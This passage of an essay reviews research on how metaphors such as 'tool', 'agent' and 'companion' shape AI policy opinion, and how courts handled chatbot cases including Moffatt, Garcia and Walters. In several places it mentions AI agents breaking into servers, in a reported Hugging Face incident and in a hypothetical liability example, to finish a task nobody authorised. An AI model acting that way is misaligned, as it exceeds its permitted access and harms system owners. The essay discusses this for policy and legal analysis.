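If "tool" draws attention to misuse and "agent" to misalignment, the choice of metaphor may affect which risks and policies people put first. To test this, researchers would need to assign metaphors at random and ask people about their priorities. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment on language models. The closest evidence comes from experiments on metaphors for crime and other political subjects, and from experiments that tested stories about AI. The metaphor experiments show roughly how large an effect to expect.

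### Crime as a beast or a virus

The best-known evidence that a metaphor can change policy preferences is Thibodeau and Boroditsky's *Metaphors We Think With* (2011). They gave 485 students a short report about crime in Addison, an invented city. Half read that crime was a "wild beast preying on" the city, and half that it was a "virus infecting" it. Both versions contained the same figures, including a rise from 330 murders a year to more than 500. The students then wrote what Addison should do. In the beast group, 74% proposed enforcement, such as more police or longer sentences, compared with 56% in the virus group. The others proposed reforms, such as better schools. Only 3% of the students said the metaphor had influenced them, and most pointed to the crime figures.

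Thibodeau and Boroditsky then ran four online experiments to find out when the metaphor works.

| What participants read | Chose enforcement, "beast" | Chose enforcement, "virus" |
|---|---|---|
| Metaphor repeated through the report (the students) | 74% | 56% |
| A single metaphorical word in the first sentence | 71% | 54% |
| No metaphor, but participants first gave a synonym for "beast" or "virus" | 64% | 65% |
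| A single word in the first sentence; participants chose an issue to investigate | 40% | 22% |
| The same, with the metaphor in the last sentence | 31% | 36% |

The synonym test showed that the word "beast" had an effect only when the report applied it to crime, so the effect did not come simply from the word making people think of cages. The word also had to come early, which suggests that readers use a metaphor to interpret what follows. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that a single metaphor could divide opinion more than party loyalty does.

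None of these experiments had a neutral version, so they couldn't show whether the beast made people tougher on crime, the virus made them softer, or both. Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, added a neutral version that read "Crime is a problem". The rest of the report contained other metaphors, such as the city's weakened "defense systems", which might reinforce either comparison, so half of their participants read a version without those metaphors.

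Steen and colleagues ran one experiment in the Netherlands and three in the United States. Participants ranked five policies, and the researchers counted how many of each person's top two were enforcement measures. In the largest experiment, with 1,026 Americans, the average was 1.05 for people who read the beast version, 1.09 for the virus version and 1.10 for the problem version. These differences are tiny, and the beast readers, if anything, favored enforcement least. The other three experiments found no effect of the metaphor either, but each had only about 250 participants, probably too few to detect a small effect.

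Reading about crime did seem to increase support for enforcement, whichever version of the report people read. Support rose in the two experiments that asked for people's preferences before and after the report, and in one of them the average went from 0.75 to 1.15. Part of this rise may be due to a difference in the questions, since the earlier one asked about a country's ten largest cities and the later one about the city in the report.

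Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015) argued in their reply, *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, that one of the five policies, a proposal for neighbourhood watch programmes and community outreach, had changed its meaning. On a scale from 0 (entirely reform) to 100 (entirely enforcement), Americans had rated it 59 in 2011 but only 37 in 2014. Steen and colleagues had counted it as enforcement. Once Thibodeau and Boroditsky counted it as reform, beast readers in the largest of Steen's experiments were 4.9 percentage points more likely than virus readers to put an enforcement policy first. In their own new experiment, the gap was 5.1 points. Under the old classification, virus readers in the combined data appeared tougher on crime than beast readers.

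They also ran an experiment with 521 participants that left out the disputed option. Street patrols were preferred to school reform by 61% of participants who read the beast metaphor and 53% of those who read the virus metaphor. That gap is less than half the one in the original student experiment and much smaller than the gap between parties, where 71% of Republicans and 49% of Democrats preferred patrols.

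Thibodeau and Boroditsky had good reason to reclassify the policy because they asked people what it meant instead of deciding for themselves. But their statistical support is weak. In their main comparisons of enforcement with reform, if the metaphor had no effect, there would still be around a 4% chance of a gap at least as large as the one they found, just under the usual 5% limit. The metaphor probably has an effect, but five to eight points is more believable than eighteen.

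### Average effects in politics

*The Persuasive Effects of Metaphor* (Sopory and Dillard, 2002), a meta-analysis, combined many experiments that compared metaphorical messages with literal ones. It found an average correlation of *r* = .07 between the use of a metaphor and a change in attitude. Metaphor use therefore accounted for about half of one percent of the differences in attitude change between people (the square of the correlation, 0.07² = 0.0049).

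An effect of this size could still decide a close vote. If opinion is evenly divided overall, a correlation of .07 means that about 53.5% of people who read the metaphor agree with the message, compared with 46.5% of those who read the literal version.

The correlation was highest, at .42 (about 18% of the differences), when the message used a single new metaphor, introduced it early and applied it to a familiar subject. AI metaphors seldom meet all these conditions. "Tool" is not new, and few readers are familiar with how a language model works. "Stochastic parrot" was new in 2021, but it described something most people had never used.

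*Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts* (Brugman, Burgers and Vis, 2019) combined 91 experiments on political subjects, with 34,783 participants in total. It separated metaphorical words from metaphorical concepts. For example, an article that says a candidate is "under fire" uses a metaphorical word. An article that covers an election entirely in terms of the candidates' strategies for winning uses the concept of politics as war, even if it contains no military words.

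The researchers measured effects with Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual answers vary.

| Type of metaphor | Effect on beliefs | Effect on attitudes | All outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Concepts | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

An effect of 0.04 would move an average person from the 50th percentile of opinion to about the 52nd, and an effect of 0.22 to about the 59th. Concepts therefore seem much more persuasive than words. But an article about campaign strategy also contains different facts from an article about the candidates' policies, which may explain some of the larger effect.

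The difference between beliefs and attitudes matters more for AI policy. Brugman and colleagues counted judgements about threats and blame as beliefs, and policy preferences as attitudes. Metaphorical words changed beliefs a little and attitudes hardly at all. So even if one experiment found that calling a model a companion makes people think it has feelings, a much larger one could still find no change in the laws they want. The meta-analysis found no clear effect on what people intended to do, and none of the 91 experiments measured actual political behaviour.

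Even these averages may be slightly too high. Small experiments tended to report larger effects than big ones, which can happen when researchers don't publish small experiments that find no effect. The average effect was 0.13 in journal articles and 0.05 in dissertations and other outlets, though this difference could be due to chance.

The averages come from comparisons between a metaphor and literal language. Two metaphors that shift opinion in opposite directions, as the beast and the virus are supposed to, could produce a larger difference. The same may be true of "tool" and "agent".

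*Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020) covers 138 experiments on political framing of all kinds, not only metaphors. Framing had medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions but negligible effects on behaviour. The effects were small in more realistic experiments where people saw competing frames, as they do with AI.

### The claim that extinction distracts from present harms

People who work on AI have long argued over which risks deserve attention. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a 2023 editorial in the journal Nature that told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* had expressed a similar worry about stories of superintelligence. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* summarises the milder view of the British House of Lords that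 exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from nearer problems, though nobody can rule out a catastrophe. Some critics add that talk of extinction benefits technology companies by drawing attention away from harms their products already cause.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings about existential risk draw the public's attention away from present harms. They ran three experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. One group read five headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read no headlines. To keep the style consistent, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines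 in the manner of the New York Times.

Headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the February experiment and 0.25 in June. If the headlines also distracted people from present harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings changed.

| What people rated about present harms | First test | Repeated in June |
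|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happened (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the fall of 0.42 looks like distraction. It came from the May experiment and narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses. The larger June experiment didn't reproduce it, and people in all four of that experiment's groups considered present harms more likely than existential ones.

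This is good evidence against the simplest version of the claim, that a person who starts worrying about extinction stops worrying about bias. But Hoes and Gilardi's main results come from separate ratings, so a participant could give every risk nine out of ten, while a legislature with time for one AI bill this year has to choose. Comparing participants with a control group also doesn't measure what people miss when coverage of one risk replaces coverage of another. If a newspaper prints a story about extinction instead of one about a biased hiring program, its readers may never learn about the program, even if the extinction story changes no one's mind.

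The Nature editorial and the House of Lords were also concerned with the attention of experts and officials, but the experiments did not study those groups. Hoes worded the finding carefully in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

These experiments don't show how people would choose between misuse and misalignment, because present harms and catastrophes can each happen with or without misuse. Deepfake pornography is a present harm caused by misuse, while a biased hiring program is a present harm that nobody may have intended. A catastrophe could come from a system that escapes human control, which would be a case of misalignment, or from a terrorist misusing AI.

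### Jobs, children and extinction

Ratings of risk don't show which messages would make people act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tried to find out by testing 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Three messages covered each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Because they had to choose, nobody could rate everything highly.

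Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk did worst. The three messages about children did similarly well. The mental health theme did badly mainly because of one message, in which a user said that an AI therapist had made them doubt what was real. People picked the other two mental health messages as the best about as often as they picked them as the worst.

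Trippenbach and colleagues openly want to mobilise the public to press politicians for rules on AI, and they accept that AI could cause human extinction. Their political aim gives them an interest in finding an effective message, but their views also make the result somewhat more believable, since the theme that did worst was the danger they consider most severe.

The researchers' conclusion that existential risk is "not an effective theme" goes further than the test allows. The forced choices measured which message people preferred, not whether any message would lead them to act, for example by writing to their representatives. A message's rank therefore doesn't show whether it works. In the researchers' focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected their own job with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The researchers also write in their summary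 that existential risk did worst in every demographic group, but people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of the six.

The larger gap in the argument is that people's concerns may lead them to support policies that don't reduce the most severe risks. Trippenbach and colleagues expect concern about jobs and children to create support for laws that do. But a voter who worries about losing her job may want a tax on automation, and a parent may want age limits on chatbots, and neither policy would stop an AI agent from breaking into a server.

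The test may also be out of date, because it took place before the break-in at Hugging Face. Trippenbach and colleagues thought extinction messages failed partly because nobody had experienced anything similar. *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), a report by the consultancy Engagious, found that participants in an early round of focus groups dismissed warnings of future danger as conjecture. For the next round, Engagious replaced references to Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei with a simple account of the Hugging Face incident. Most participants had never heard of it, many were horrified, and the warnings became much more persuasive.

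Focus groups are small, and Engagious did not assign people to the two scripts at random. Removing three well-known executives may also have helped, since some people distrust them. Still, a real break-in would plausibly persuade people more than a prediction. If so, a new fact changed people's minds, and a campaigner couldn't have produced the same result in 2025 by choosing a better metaphor.

### From one sentence to a whole article

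The length of a message seems to matter. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, a national American survey, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) found that single sentences, shown together with pictures, changed support for developing AI by at most three percentage points. Support was 58% among people who read no description, 59% among those who read that AI could improve lives and solve many problems, and 55% among those who read that it could disrupt lives and even end humanity.

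An American experiment in May 2024 used mock news articles of about 400 words. One article predicted that AI would bring better diagnoses, safer streets and personalised teaching, while the other predicted harm in the same areas. The researchers measured opinions on seven-point scales and compared each article's readers with people who had read only a definition of AI.

| Change compared with the definition alone | After the article on benefits | After the article on risks |
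|---|---|---|
| Belief that AI will have good effects on jobs, health care and other areas | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Support for federal regulation of AI | No clear effect | +0.21 |

The article on risks changed beliefs about four times as much as it changed support for regulation. In Brugman's meta-analysis, policy preferences also moved less than beliefs. The results suggest that good news about AI doesn't easily reduce demand for regulation. People may think a useful technology needs rules too, as they do with medicines and cars.

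The survey ended early for anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, which may have distorted these results because people in the comparison group had no article to skip. The groups who read an article therefore lost their least patient members, and patient people may hold different views about AI. The two articles also made different factual claims, so the experiment tested arguments and information as well as wording.

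### Stories sent to state legislators

Stories may also influence legislators without first changing public opinion. Schiff and Schiff tested this in late 2021. With a think tank, they emailed about 7,300 legislators from every American state an invitation to an online seminar on AI. Some emails told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after facial recognition software misidentified him. Others offered expert information with a fact sheet. A comparison group received only basic information about the think tank.

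The researchers recorded whether legislators opened the linked story or fact sheet and whether they registered for or attended the seminar. Stories increased engagement by 30% over the basic email, and expert information did about as well. Emails about economic competition did about as well as emails about social and ethical problems, regardless of the legislator's party.

The 30% is a relative increase, for example from 10 legislators in 100 to 13. A click shows interest, but it doesn't show that a legislator agrees or would vote accordingly. The experiment's strength is that, unlike the others, it measured what real legislators (or perhaps their staff) did when they didn't know they were being tested.

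Legislators in states that had not yet passed a law on AI were more likely to respond. A story, and perhaps a metaphor, may be most likely to influence legislators before they have settled on a way of thinking about a subject. Reaching them that early was easier in 2021, a year before ChatGPT, than it is now.

### An experiment on misuse and misalignment

The AI experiments above varied stories, arguments and information, but none compared "parrot", "tool", "agent" and "companion" while keeping everything else the same. *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), from the communications research organisation FrameWorks Institute, used experimental surveys to develop advice on how to talk about AI. The institute wanted to shift public discussion, not to compare misuse with misalignment. Khadpe and colleagues changed only the metaphor for a travel bot, which is close to the right method,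 but they asked people about using the bot, not about policy.

A suitable experiment could work like this:

1. Everyone reads the same short article about two incidents that caused equal losses. In one, criminals use a language model to write fraudulent emails. In the other, a model breaks into a company's server to finish a task, although nobody told it to. The order of the incidents varies at random.
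2. The article's first sentence calls the model a parrot, a tool, an agent, a companion or, for the comparison group, a computer program. Nothing else changes. Every group learns that the model can browse the web and run commands, because otherwise "agent" would give its readers extra information.
3. Participants say what they believe about the model, such as whether it can pursue a goal. They then divide 100 points of a government budget between stopping people from misusing AI and stopping AI systems from doing things nobody intended.
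4. They choose between policy packages. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used this method, called a conjoint experiment, in seven countries and found that people generally put safety ahead of innovation. Here the packages could combine identity checks on users, which address misuse, with containment tests for developers, which address misalignment. Because the combinations vary at random, researchers can work out how much each policy matters to people.
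5. Some weeks later, the same people answer again without rereading the article.

The dispute over neighbourhood watch shows why the researchers should also ask a separate group, at the same time, which risk each policy addresses. An independent audit of an AI company, for example, could address either risk. The researchers should publish their classification of the policies before they see the results.

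The researchers could also measure behaviour by inviting participants to sign a real petition. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) included signatures on Change.org in an experiment on AI and jobs with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy.

The experiment would have to be very large. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups, each group needs about 15.7/*d*² people, where *d* is the difference in standard deviations. If a single word changes beliefs by 0.27 standard deviations, as in Brugman's meta-analysis, about 215 people per group are enough. If it changes policy preferences by only 0.03, each group needs more than 17,000. Researchers who can't recruit that many people could compare only "tool" with "agent", the pair most likely to move opinions in opposite directions, and repeat the metaphor throughout the article, but participants would then see the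 metaphor more often than most newspaper readers do.

Researchers should also decide beforehand how large a difference would matter. If "agent" readers gave misalignment 52 of the 100 points and "tool" readers gave it 49, the difference would be statistically significant with enough participants, but a minister could reasonably ignore it. It would also help if some participants read about only one of the incidents, so that researchers could compare the effect of the word with the effect of the event. The event had a large effect in Carro and Lagnado's experiments on blame.

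## How courts have chosen between tool, product, speaker and agent

Judges usually explain their decisions in writing, so a metaphor's influence is easier to look for in a judgment than in a voter's views. For each case, it helps to ask whether existing law would have led to the same result without the metaphor. Written reasons can't fully settle this, because a judge may reach a decision first and then pick a metaphor that supports it.

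### Search engines and newspapers

Courts are supposed to treat like cases alike, so an argument about a new technology often becomes an argument about which older thing it resembles. Maas's *AI is Like…* adds that judges tend to see new things in terms of familiar ones, and that extending an old rule takes less work than developing a new one. An analogy also lets judges avoid deep disagreements, since two judges with different theories of why free speech matters can still agree that a search engine is like a newspaper.

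American courts made that comparison in the mid-2000s, when people accused search engines of censorship. In *Langdon v. Google* (2007), a man asked a court to make Google carry advertisements for his political websites. The court refused, relying partly on a Supreme Court decision that a state can't force a newspaper to print a politician's reply to criticism. Comparing Google to a telephone company would have favoured Langdon, because telephone companies generally have to carry everyone's calls. Part of his case would have failed anyway, because he relied on a constitutional right that protects people from the government, not from companies.

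Chatbots raise a similar problem under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 American law that protects online services from liability for what their users post. Maas notes that a chatbot's maker might get some protection if courts see the chatbot as a kind of search engine, but not if they think it creates content of its own. According to an article in the National Law Review, the defence is very unlikely to succeed. Judges may not need the search-engine comparison, because the protection depends on whether somebody else provided the information, and they can determine that from how the chatbot produced the sentence in dispute.

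### An AI inventor in Australia

Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, applied for a patent in Australia and named his AI system, DABUS, as the inventor. The Commissioner of Patents rejected the application, saying that an inventor has to be human. In 2021 Justice Jonathan Beach of the Federal Court of Australia disagreed.

According to an article in The Conversation, Beach found that "inventor" names a function that a person or a thing can perform, much as a "dishwasher" can be a kitchen worker or an appliance. He also explained DABUS by analogy with human neurons and concluded that it could count as autonomous, and so might meet the requirements for an inventor.

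The Full Federal Court overturned the decision in 2022, holding that Australian patent law requires a human inventor, and the High Court refused to hear a further appeal. This requirement made the similarity to a brain irrelevant, because even a machine that worked exactly like a brain would not be human.

Beach probably didn't need the brain comparison either. Once he had decided that a machine could be an inventor, the remaining question was whether DABUS had invented something without a human inventor. He could have answered that from evidence about how it worked, without mentioning neurons. His reading of the word "inventor" mattered more. Appeal courts in the United States and Britain also relied on their readings of their patent statutes when they rejected Thaler's claims for the same machine.

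The brain comparison was familiar to Australian lawyers. An article in The Conversation reviewed nearly 50 papers that used the term "neural network" in Australian law journals between 2015 and 2021. Two-thirds of the explanations referred to the mind or to biological neurons, while only three papers engaged with the mathematics beyond a broad reference to statistics. The article argues that such metaphors are leading judges and policymakers astray. However, Thaler's eventual defeat suggests that a familiar metaphor can have little effect on the law when a statute conflicts with it.

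### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022, on the day their grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that customers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the date on the ticket, but it linked to a page that ruled out refunds after travel. Moffatt paid $1,630.36 for two flights that would have cost $979.48 at the reduced fare, and Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

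In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), a small claims case at British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. Rivers, who decided the case, summarized this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, a phrase often wrongly attributed to the airline. He called the argument "remarkable" and replied that the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website". He awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

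The result followed from ordinary negligent misrepresentation law. A business must take reasonable care to give customers accurate information, and a customer who reasonably relies on a careless error can recover the loss. Air Canada would very likely have lost even if Rivers had compared the chatbot to an employee at a ticket desk, since employers are generally liable for what their staff tell customers in the course of their work. The airline could have been helped only by treating the chatbot as independent, and it offered no reason to do so.

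The website comparison mattered more to the narrower question of whether Moffatt should have checked the chatbot's answer. Rivers saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of a website is accurate and another isn't. Someone who saw the chatbot as an experimental program that often makes mistakes might have expected Moffatt to follow the link.

*Moffatt* is famous but has limited value as precedent, because the tribunal's decisions don't bind courts and neither side had a lawyer. Air Canada gave no information about how its chatbot worked, so the decision doesn't establish that the chatbot was a language model. The airline also tried to rely on its contract terms without supplying a copy. Barry Sookman's blog post *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes the ruling as an incremental step from earlier cases about pre-programmed tools, which seems right.

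### A companion app in Florida

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes the companion app Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. He had spent months in intimate conversations with the app's chatbots, mostly ones that imitated characters from *Game of Thrones*. Garcia also sued the company's two founders and Google, where they had developed similar technology.

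Character Technologies compared the app to media that the First Amendment protects. According to Courthouse News, its lawyers cited earlier lawsuits that blamed suicides on an Ozzy Osbourne song and on Dungeons & Dragons, and argued that "the medium makes no difference". In a passage reproduced in George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), they also argued that the app was a service and that product liability didn't apply to services or ideas. Garcia compared the app to a defective product. She complained that it didn't check users' ages, didn't let them exclude indecent content, and had characters that stuttered and said "uhm" as people do.

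Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled on these arguments in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) and allowed most of the claims to proceed. At that stage, she had to take Garcia's factual allegations as true.

On free speech, Conway objected that the company had compared the chatbots to characters in video games and to people on social media without explaining how the app resembled those media, which she considered the deciding question. The Supreme Court protects video games because they communicate ideas through characters, dialogue and plot. Conway also drew on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett. A company chooses a message when it programs an algorithm to delete posts supporting a particular opinion. Barrett asked whether it still does so when it tells a language model to remove "hateful" posts and lets the model decide what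 is hateful. Conway thought Character.AI's output was closer to the second situation, and was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that it was speech.

On product liability, Florida's highest court follows a legal text that gives only tangible examples of products, such as a car, a water heater and a chair. Courts generally don't count ideas or words as products. But a Florida trial court treated the Lyft app as a product when a plaintiff hit by a Lyft driver claimed that the app's design had distracted the driver. Conway followed the same reasoning and held that Character.AI was a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it.

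Conway used different comparisons for different legal questions. When she decided that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, she compared the company to a beer seller who had challenged an age limit on behalf of young male customers. She compared the chatbot's output to an AI moderator's, and the app to Lyft's. In a footnote, she held that a chatbot is not a "person" with constitutional rights, citing a case about a talking cat. Summarizing the ruling as treating the chatbot as either a tool or an agent would therefore leave out most of what the court decided.

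#### What the product comparison changed

Without the product comparison, Garcia would have lost her claims for strict product liability, which don't require proof of carelessness. Her negligence claim would probably have survived, because Conway based it on the rule that anyone who creates a foreseeable risk and can control it must take precautions, and this rule applies to services as well as products. The claim for deceptive business practices didn't depend on the comparison either. It rested partly on the allegation that many of the characters, when asked, insisted they were real people.

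The product comparison also helped Garcia pursue a second defendant, Google. If an app is a product, the language model inside it can be a component, like the brakes in a car, and the maker of a defective component may be liable. Conway allowed this claim against Google to proceed, along with a claim that Google had aided Character Technologies.

Whether a court considers a whole platform or its individual features can matter as much as what it compares them to. Conway cited a California state court that had found Facebook as a whole more like a service than a product. A federal court in the same state had considered the features that allegedly harmed young users of social media, and found them similar enough to tangible goods for a product claim. European courts will have less need for such comparisons, since the EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly covers software.

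"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also appears in Conway's order. Garcia's complaint, quoting the paper, alleged that Google's staff knew people might "ascribe too much meaning" to a model's text, and Conway repeated those words when she explained the alleged defect. The paper helped to show that somebody had foreseen the danger. Because it reached the judge through the complaint, the public did not need to adopt the phrase "stochastic parrot" for the paper to be used in the case. The relevant point was about how readers interpret text, and Garcia could have made it without the parrot metaphor.

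#### Whether the output is speech

The company argued that the First Amendment barred all of Garcia's claims, so treating the chatbot's output as speech could have decided the whole case. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) criticised Conway's reluctance to do so. *The Listener's First Amendment* (Dobson Santiago, 2026) objects that Conway asked the wrong question. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a restriction on foreign communist propaganda sent by post because of the rights of the Americans who wanted to receive it, even though the foreign governments that sent it had doubtful rights. On this approach, a court can protect the rights of a chatbot's readers without deciding whether the chatbot is itself a speaker.

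This is a good way to avoid an unhelpful metaphor, but a court still has to decide which lawsuits to allow. Dobson Santiago would protect expression while letting plaintiffs challenge a system's design, and admits that a chatbot's design and expression are often the same. A lawnmower's missing blade guard is a defect that doesn't involve expression, whereas if a company designs a chatbot to hold a lonely teenager's attention with manipulative language, the defect is the language itself. Conway's distinction between the app and the expressions within it has the same weakness, because she listed the characters' human mannerisms among the design choices, and a written "uhm" is also part of the output.

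No appeal court will resolve this question in Garcia's case. Conway refused to allow an early appeal in July 2025, as the National Law Review notes. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reported in January that the parties had agreed to settle and that the court had dismissed the case, with 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the lawsuit. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the agreement in principle covered several families' lawsuits. The question may arise again in California, where a court is coordinating about a dozen similar lawsuits against OpenAI.

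Character.AI has since entered bankruptcy proceedings and is looking for a buyer, according to *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). A future plaintiff who wins every argument about products and speech against such a company might therefore still collect very little, unless the court also accepts that a richer company supplied a component.

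### ChatGPT and the radio host

Two days before Conway's ruling, a Georgia court decided a defamation case that Mark Walters, a radio host, had brought against OpenAI over false output from ChatGPT. A journalist, Frederick Riehl, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun-rights group, and it wrongly answered that Walters was accused of embezzling the group's money. Riehl was suspicious and found within 90 minutes that the accusation was false.

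Walters, in *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*, treated OpenAI as the publisher of the accusation. Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025) reported that the brief also called the company "the high-tech equivalent of the neighborhood gossip". The brief made this comparison because gossips, like OpenAI, say they don't know whether a story is true before they tell it.

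Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI in Walters's defamation suit on three grounds, which Eric Goldman's blog post *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* sets out. First, a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, because Riehl had seen repeated warnings and knew that ChatGPT invented things. Second, Walters had no evidence that OpenAI had been careless. Third, he had admitted that he suffered no actual damage.

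The gossip comparison resembles the bullshitter metaphor, and American defamation law uses a similar idea. A public figure such as Walters can win only by proving "actual malice", which means that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Such recklessness closely resembles Frankfurt's indifference to truth. But Cason considered whether the company, not the model, was indifferent, and OpenAI's expert had testified, without contradiction, that the company had gone to great lengths to reduce errors. A developer could therefore avoid liability even if its model were completely indifferent to truth.

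Cason did adopt one comparison when she asked what a "reasonable publisher" in OpenAI's position would have done. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT at all, knowing that it would make things up. Cason replied that this would make OpenAI liable for every error, however careful it had been, which is strict liability rather than negligence. Walters might have avoided that objection by suing over a defective product, because product law allows strict liability. But under Conway's approach that claim would probably have failed too, because a false sentence about a man would count as expression within the app rather than a defect in it.

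The claim would have failed under any metaphor, because there was no damage and the reader didn't believe the statement. Goldman, a law professor, thinks the case was so weak that it offers limited guidance for others. He points out that if warnings are enough to defeat a claim, nobody will win a defamation case against a chatbot's developer. Measuring OpenAI against industry practice also favours OpenAI, because it largely sets that practice.

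*Moffatt* allowed a person to believe a chatbot and *Walters* did not, but the facts explain this apparent conflict better than the metaphors do. Moffatt was a customer who asked an airline about its own fares, whereas Riehl asked a general-purpose chatbot about a lawsuit that he had good reason to think it couldn't have information about.

### Employees and legal agents

All of these disputes about language models concern what a chatbot told somebody. Courts have had fewer chances to decide who pays when an AI agent does something its user didn't ask for, such as breaking into a server. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reported a federal ruling in April, but that case also concerns a chatbot's conversations, and the judge decided only that it could proceed alongside related state cases.

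Some legal scholars propose treating an AI agent like an employee. Under the rule of *respondeat superior*, an employer must pay for harm that an employee wrongfully causes in the course of the job, even if the employer chose and supervised the employee carefully. The justification is that the employer profits from the work and is in a good position to prevent harm or insure against it. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin make the related argument that nobody should be able to lower the standard of care they owe to others by replacing a human agent with an AI.

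Suppose a shop tells an AI agent to find out what its competitors charge, and the agent breaks into a competitor's computer and damages it. The shop took every reasonable precaution. The table shows, in simplified form, who would have to pay under common-law rules if a court fully accepted each comparison.

| The agent is like | Who would have to pay |
|---|---|
| A tool | Probably not the shop, since it was careful |
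| A defective product | The maker, if the competitor can prove a defect |
| An employee | The shop, if the break-in was part of the job |
| An independent contractor | Usually not the shop |
| A legal person acting for itself | The agent, which has no money |

The comparison would matter far more here than it did for Air Canada. A careless shop would probably be liable whether the agent was treated as a tool, an employee or a contractor, because courts can hold people responsible for their own negligence in all three cases. If the shop was careful, the choice between employee and contractor could decide the case. Both do work for someone else, so calling the system an "agent" doesn't settle whether the shop has to pay.

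The employee comparison also has a gap, because it might excuse the shop from liability in the most worrying cases of misalignment. Courts usually ask whether an employee was at least partly trying to serve the employer. An employee who breaks into a competitor's office to get a price list may be, while one who breaks in to steal jewellery for himself is not. An AI agent that attacks a computer to finish its assigned task resembles the first employee, and an agent that has developed some other goal resembles the second.

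The main objection is that the law of agency requires two legal persons. As Desai and Riedl point out, software can't consent to act for somebody. The objection also applies to an employer's liability, which is usually for a wrong the employee committed. Software owes nobody a duty of care, so strictly speaking it commits no wrong for the employer to be liable for. A defendant could therefore use the employee metaphor to argue that the claim fails.

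The objection is weaker when the alleged agent is the company behind the software, because a company can be sued and can pay. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant claimed that employers' screening software had discriminated against him. In 2024 a federal judge in California let him proceed against Workday, the software's maker, as the employers' agent under anti-discrimination law, because the employers had allegedly delegated the job of rejecting candidates to the company.

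For other cases, a legislature could treat an AI agent's actions as the deployer's own, as already suggested for blame leakage, without calling the software an employee. The deployer would have to pay if a person doing the same thing would have been negligent, and the victim would not have to prove that the software owed a duty. This rule would be harsh on a small shop that could not have foreseen the break-in, so the legislature would also have to decide whether the shop could recover the money from the developer.

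## Metaphors in statutes and government language

A legislature can use a definition to settle a question that lawyers would otherwise argue by analogy. If a statute defines software as a product, for example, a claimant no longer has to argue that a chatbot is like a physical product such as a water heater. Several recent laws and bills treat AI systems as companions, products or agents. It is hard to tell whether these metaphors made any difference, because most of the laws and bills followed deaths, lawsuits or break-ins that would have put pressure on lawmakers whatever the systems were called.

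### Companion chatbots in California, New York and China

California's SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, took effect at the start of 2026. *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025), the text of the law, defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs". Having "anthropomorphic features" and being able to keep up a relationship over several conversations both count towards meeting those needs. The definition depends on what the chatbot can do, so a company can't avoid the law by calling its product an assistant. A general-purpose chatbot that remembers its users and chats about their day could plausibly qualify.

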